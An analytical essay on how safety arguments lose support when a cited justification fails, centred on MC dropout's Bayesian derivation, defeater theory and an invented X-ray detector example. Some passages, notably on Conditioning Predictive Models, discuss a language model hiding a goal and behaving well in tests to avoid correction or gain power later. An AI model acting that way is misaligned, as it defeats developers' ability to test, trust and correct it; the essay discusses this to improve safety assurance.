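Half the articles citing the old papers were still favourable to vitamin E five years after the trial. This probably overstates support for vitamin E in medicine as a whole, because researchers who had given up on it had less reason to cite those papers. By 2006 the two papers' annual citations had fallen to 20% of their peak, while those of other articles from the same journal and year were still at 55% of their 1997 level. Tatsioni and colleagues also rated 29 articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Of these, 21% were favourable and only 41%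 were clearly unfavourable.

They found similar persistence for two other claims. In 2006, 62.5% of articles citing an influential paper on beta-carotene still favoured it for preventing cancer, ten years after trials had found no benefit or even harm, though this figure comes from only 16 articles. For oestrogen as protection against dementia, the figure was 61.7% of 47 articles, two years after the main trial.

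Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen argued that the trials had used the wrong form or dose, enrolled patients who were too old or already too ill, or followed them for too short a time. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that some of these objections may be right. But they found that defenders had raised almost every possible kind of bias or difference, which they considered consistent with a belief "defended at all cost". By contrast, nine of the ten articles favourable to beta-carotene did not cite any of the trials that contradicted them.

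These results give some support to the idea that researchers don't read the criticism. Among articles from 2001 and 2005, 10 of the 44 that cited the HOPE trial were favourable to vitamin E, compared with 50 of the 68 that didn't cite it. Favourable articles were also much more common in specialist journals than in general medical ones. But some authors may have known about the trial and left it out, and Tatsioni and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell these authors from those who didn't know about it.

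The comparison with AI is limited because the HOPE trial contradicted the reason for taking vitamin E, that it prevents heart disease, whereas the flaw in the theory behind MC dropout doesn't change how many errors Shen and colleagues' filter caught. The closer parallel to the favourable citations is the claim that dropout passes are samples from a posterior, which authors still repeat, citing the original paper.

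In *Irreproducible research and a typology of replication efforts*, Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) use "vampire articles" to mean unretracted papers that people still cite with approval even though others cannot reproduce their findings. One of their examples is a 2006 paper that predicted the near-total depletion of many important fish stocks within 48 years. It drew 11 rebuttals, and in 2009 its lead author published a more hopeful analysis. An earlier study they quote found that 97% of the citations to the 2006 paper were uncritical and didn't mention the rebuttals.

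Gal and Ghahramani's paper doesn't fit this definition, because its problem is a flawed derivation, not a failure to reproduce its experiments. But Treves and colleagues also worry less when people cite a paper for something other than its mistaken finding, such as a step in its methods. By that standard, citing Gal and Ghahramani as the source of a procedure is harmless, and the HER2 filter relies only on the procedure. Hoebel and colleagues' statement about epistemic uncertainty, however, depends on the derivation. Treves and colleagues recommend that journals permanently link rebuttals to the original article, so that anyone who looked up the dropout paper would at least see the 2018 criticism.

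## What happens to a safety argument that cites a failed justification?

When a justification fails, a safety argument that cites it loses support for every conclusion that depended on it, though those conclusions may still be true. The loss is small if direct tests support the same conclusions. It is larger if developers relied on the justification to extend test results to new conditions, and it can be total if nobody can test the conclusions.

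### Claims, evidence and warrants

A safety argument starts with a broad claim, such as that a braking system is acceptably safe, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe the result as a tree in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making such arguments more rigorous. Evidential steps at the bottom of the tree connect a claim to a test or an observation, and reasoning steps above them combine several claims into a broader one.

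The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of a single step in an argument in 1958. In his best-known example, which *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) recounts, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers Harry's birth in Bermuda as the data. The warrant connecting the two is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. Hitchcock and Verheij's introduction to a 2006 collection on Toulmin's work explains that a challenger can then ask why anyone should accept the warrant. The answer is its backing, which might be a statute or a set of statistics.

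For example, a network outlines the prostate on a scan, and the scan gets a low uncertainty score. The low score is the data, and the claim is that the outline is correct. The warrant is that low scores usually go with correct outlines. Its backing could be the Bayesian derivation or a count of how often low-scoring outlines turned out to be wrong. If the derivation fails, the count can still back the warrant, but only for scans like the ones in the count.

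### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

A defeater is new information that removes the justification for a conclusion. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater for the inference from Herbert's report. The report no longer supports anything, but Simon's statement is no reason to think it false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

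There are both kinds of defeater for MC dropout. The undefined divergence undercuts its derivation. Djupskås and colleagues measured flat uncertainty, which is a rebutting defeater for the general claim that dropout becomes less certain away from its training data. Their result is still a reason to doubt that claim for a detector with a different network, but tests of that detector could outweigh it.

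In Pollock's account, a defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon turned out to be unreliable, Herbert's report would count again. Hron and colleagues' repair of the dropout derivation defeats the objection that the objective is undefined. It does not defeat Osband's objection that the spread need not shrink with more data, so the argument from the posterior remains undercut.

For Pollock, a conclusion also stays justified as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated. A claim supported by a sound test therefore survives the loss of a theoretical argument for it. But many claims in a safety argument depend on every claim below them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for this case. Anyone who doubts a step attaches the doubt to the diagram. That step and every claim that depends on it, up to the top, then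 count as unsupported, though not necessarily false. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, unless the remaining risk is small enough to accept explicitly.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to the most capable AI systems. A safety case for such a system is incomplete until its developers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

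These rules help only if someone raises the doubt. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe treats each step as sound until a user attaches a defeater. They prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a defeater also records what is wrong. But a citation of Gal and Ghahramani would count as sound until someone who knew the criticism objected. Many researchers who cite the paper don't mention the criticism. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends showing undercutting defeaters in the diagram, since engineers often deal with them only implicitly.

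### Conditions that a theory needs

Bloomfield and Rushby also want reasoning steps to be deductive, meaning that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one. This usually forces developers to write down extra conditions. In one of their examples, the fraction $x/y$ makes sense only if another claim ensures that $y$ is not zero. The dropout derivation lacks such a condition. Its KL divergence divides by the prior probability, which is zero for some weight settings that dropout can produce. A reviewer who insisted on deductive steps would have asked for a claim that rules this out.

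Fixing the undefined divergence would not have completed the argument. To conclude that a detector will hand over unfamiliar scans, one would also have to show that the exact posterior gives uncertain predictions for them, that dropout's distribution is close enough to the posterior to do the same, and that the resulting scores exceed the threshold. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation establishes none of these.

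Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers write up such theories separately from any one safety argument, so that others can review and reuse them. A separate review would have had a better chance of finding the error. But when a theory is reused, a single error in it undercuts every argument that relies on it.

### What the rationale was for

Some rationales add no support to a safety argument that already has direct tests. For example, the error counts for Shen and colleagues' HER2 filter support using it without the Bayesian label. The main danger is that the word "Bayesian" will lead readers to trust the filter on samples unlike those in the test.

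A safety argument can also use a theoretical justification to extend test results to new conditions. CLIN-LLM used the dropout theory this way when it relied on the score for unseen data. Tests on familiar cases provide little evidence about unseen kinds of data, so the argument depends on the theory there. If the theory fails, any test results still hold, but only for the tested conditions.

A failed justification weakens a safety argument most when it was the only support for a claim that nobody can test, such as the claim that a language model isn't hiding a goal. A model that hid one might behave well in tests to avoid correction, so good behaviour is weak evidence. Developers who believe the claim because of a theory about training will have no results to support it if the theory fails.

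This order ranks claims by how much support they lose, not by how dangerous they are. An unsupported claim about a chatbot's tone matters less than an overextended one about a car's brakes. The same citation can also be essential to one claim in a document and unnecessary to another. Where Yan and colleagues measured their prostate tool's errors, the dropout derivation is unnecessary, but anyone who trusts the score on unusual anatomy is relying on that derivation. A quick way to find out what a citation supports is to delete it and see which claims no longer have a reason.

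### An invented example

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The software runs the network 50 times on each image with dropout on. If the resulting uncertainty estimate is above a threshold, a radiologist reads the image. Otherwise, the hospital accepts the network's answer. The developers claim that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted answers will be wrong.

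They tested the detector on X-rays from the hospital's only scanner. The threshold let through 3,000 answers, and all of them were right. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is 0.1% for 3,000 cases. So the developers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A single error would have raised that limit to about 0.16%.

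This calculation doesn't involve a posterior. It would be just as valid if the threshold applied to the size of the image file instead of a dropout score. It requires that the developers fixed the threshold before the test and that the images encountered in use resemble those in the test.

The hospital then buys a second scanner, whose images look different. The developers argue that MC dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior, so these unfamiliar images will also get high uncertainty and go to the radiologist. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 images come from the new scanner. Of the other 9,800, the hospital accepts the detector's answer on 90%, or 8,820, with at most about 9 errors. If all 200 unfamiliar images go to the radiologist, the claim holds. But if half of them get low uncertainty scores and the detector misreads a fifth of those, it makes 20 more errors, and the error rate among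 accepted answers could be as high as 0.32%.

The 3,000 right answers can't settle which of these will happen. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of how well evidence separates a claim from its negation. If the evidence has probability $a$ when the claim is true and $b$ when it is false, the measure is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the developers want to know whether the error rate on familiar images is 0.01% or 0.2%. The probability of 3,000 right answers in a row is 74% at the lower rate and 0.2% at the higher, so the measure is 0.99. The measure is 0 for the claim that images from the new scanner will get high uncertainty, because none of the test images came from that scanner. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact values, and a rough judgement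 would lead to the same conclusion here.

Once the derivation fails, the claim about unfamiliar images is unsupported. The overall claim depends on it, so it is unsupported too, even though the detector might hand over every image from the new scanner. The claim about familiar images is unaffected.

### The KL result in an argument about safe prediction

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) cite Korbak's Bayesian proof for the KL penalty in a safety argument. They propose that a language model that only predicts text could do useful work, such as AI safety research, by predicting what capable people would write. The plan requires a model that really is a predictor, not an agent that behaves like one during training to gain power later. They distinguish the training goal, what the model should be doing internally, from the training rationale, the reason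 to expect training to produce such a model.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that training on ordinary text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting models may cover the remaining risk. RLHF complicates this argument because it might turn a predictor into an agent. In the more hopeful case, which the paper calls the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text, but under some condition, such as that the text is helpful.

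*Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on the same work, offers the KL result as a reason to believe this. It says that a KL penalty would be an effective way of ensuring that the hypothesis holds if "Korbak et al.'s theoretical result holds in practice". But it treats results about the end point of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It doesn't take the formal result to cover training that relies on early stopping or on PPO's limits instead of an explicit penalty, although it suggests that the difference may not matter much. It also notes that RLHF models lose variety, contrary to the theory, which suggests that there could be other, more harmful departures from it.

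These hedges were sensible because real training can end far from the posterior. A reader of the post had a related worry that developers use penalties so weak that training may resemble a Bayesian update on 50 copies of each example.

Even if a model matched the posterior perfectly, the proof by Korbak and colleagues would not establish the conditioning hypothesis, because it covers only how probable each answer is. The hypothesis is about what kind of process produces the answers and how the model will behave on new prompts. A predictor and an agent with a hidden goal could give the same answers with the same probabilities on every training prompt. The theorem remains correct, but the safety claim needs support beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the hypothesis is about how a model generalises, not how much reward it gets. Their plan also relies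 on inspecting the model.

They suggest making the Bayesian reading more exact by changing the reward. Developers could ask people how likely an answer is to have some property, such as being true, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If the estimate is 80% and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, the optimum multiplies the model's original probability for that answer by 0.8 before rescaling, just as Bayes' rule would. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it multiplies by 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The match with Bayes' rule therefore requires setting $\beta$ to 1, which developers may not want to do.

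### Guidance and safety cases

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can use MC dropout without depending much on its theory. It advises makers and users of medical sensors that measure blood flow by shining light on the skin, as many smartwatches do. Software can use the sensors' signals to estimate blood pressure or detect an irregular heartbeat. The guide presents MC dropout as a way to include epistemic uncertainty without training several networks.

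The paper presents it only as a hypothesis that dropout samples from a single peak of the posterior, and adds that dropout would then miss the rest of the posterior's variability. Even this hypothesis may be too generous, because the exact posterior in the one-weight example has only one peak, and dropout still gets its width wrong.

Harris and colleagues want developers to validate an uncertainty estimate whichever method produced it, rather than trust it because of its source. In one of their examples, a clinician prescribes a drug if a measurement is above a limit. The device reports an interval that supposedly contains the true value with 95% probability. If the real probability is 80%, the clinician is more confident than the evidence justifies.

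They also warn that an average over a whole test set can hide problems, since a clinician treating one patient needs the uncertainty estimate for that patient to be right. They suggest checking subsets as well, for example by comparing noisy signals with clean ones. A safety argument that followed this advice would be almost as strong without any mention of the posterior, at least for the kinds of signal tested.

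*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides patterns for safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to build a safety case for software that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake. The AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, so a theoretical citation would be a small part of such a case, but it could still matter a great deal if a claim near the top of the argument depended on it.

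*The missing link* (2021), which gives a template for arguing that an automated car's perception software is safe, has a stricter rule. Developers may generalise from test results only in the lowest claims, directly above the evidence, and every step higher up should be deductive. Under this rule, developers could not loosely appeal to Bayesian theory to get from good results on familiar roads to a claim about all roads. They would have to state the missing conditions and find evidence for them.

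*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, is more critical of the methods themselves. It attributes the popularity of MC dropout to its simplicity, and describes Bayesian methods as either too computationally demanding or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. That is a reason to test a dropout score especially carefully before relying on it in a car, but a survey's general conclusion can't replace a test of the particular system.

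Published research often lacks the results that would make the theory unnecessary. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies of systems that detect disease in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Most used heat maps or similar explanations, which Fahad and colleagues caution don't automatically prove clinical validity, causal reasoning or safety. Clinicians had not evaluated most of the maps. Only one or two studies estimated uncertainty, and according to the review, researchers rarely report how well calibrated such estimates are or what score should trigger a referral.

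One of those studies used MC dropout to detect diabetic eye disease and reported 97.68% accuracy. Accuracy measures how often the network was right, not whether its uncertainty was high when it was wrong. The study also set no referral threshold, so there is no referral rule to test. An argument that such a system will refer its doubtful cases would have to rely on the theory, even for patients like those in the study.

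### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers would say that users don't need a theory. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt this view to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. They assess reliability through verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later applied the approach to algorithms more generally in *Beyond transparency* (2025).

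This reply is a good defence of the HER2 filter, and of engineers who kept using Adam after 2018, because in both cases people could measure what they needed to know. It works less well under distribution shift, where a process that was reliable in the old conditions may not be reliable in the new ones. The hypothetical detector is reliable if its process is described as "reading X-rays from the old scanner", but may not be if it is described as "reading chest X-rays". Both descriptions are accurate, and reliabilism alone doesn't settle which to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

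Expert knowledge can justify applying a track record to new conditions. If an engineer knows that the new scanner's images differ only in brightness, and that the detector corrects for brightness before doing anything else, that is a good reason to expect the old results to carry over. But the reason is theoretical, and could turn out to be wrong just as the derivation did. The reliabilist can trust the technique without an explanation under the conditions where it was tested, but needs some reason to trust it elsewhere.

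A safety argument also has to convince people who didn't build the system. If a detector were reliable on unfamiliar images but nobody knew it, a hospital deciding whether to buy it would have no grounds for confidence.

### Repairing the argument

The simplest repair is to restate the claim so that the evidence covers it. The detector's developers could limit their claim to images from the old scanner. The software would then have to read the scanner's name from each image file and send all but the old scanner's images to a radiologist. The radiologist would read more images, but the argument would no longer depend on dropout to recognise an unfamiliar scanner. It still wouldn't cover changes the file doesn't record, such as an unusual implant in the patient's chest.

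The developers could instead test the property directly. If they ran 59 images from the new scanner through the detector and all 59 got high uncertainty, they could say with 95% confidence that the threshold misses fewer than 5% of such images. The threshold would then miss at most about 10 of the 200. Even if the detector misread all 10, the overall error rate would be no higher than about 0.21%. That is twice the rate originally claimed, so the claim would still have to change, and the confidence that both limits hold is only guaranteed to be 90%. Each further kind of unfamiliar image would need its own test. Since nobody can list every kind, some doubt will remain, and the hospital will have to decide whether to accept it.

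A better theorem, such as the one behind conformal prediction, can help with part of the problem. As Harris and colleagues explain, with $n$ held-out cases and a chosen error rate $\alpha$, the probability that the method's set of answers contains the right one is between

$$1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 999 held-out cases and a target error rate of 5%, the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer is between 95% and 95.1%, however bad the network is. A bad network produces sets too large to be useful. The theorem assumes that new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The second scanner breaks this assumption. But the hospital can monitor the data for such problems, whereas it cannot check how close the network is to a posterior that nobody can compute.

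Authors can drop a failed rationale if none of their results depend on it, as with the HER2 filter. If the citation was the only support for a claim, they have to drop the claim too, because it is unsupported whether or not they keep the citation.

Developers who dismiss a doubt should write down why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reason for raising or dismissing it and the assumptions behind that judgement. If the detector's developers had dismissed the doubt about unfamiliar images because the hospital had only one scanner, and had recorded that reason, they would have known to reopen it when the hospital bought another.
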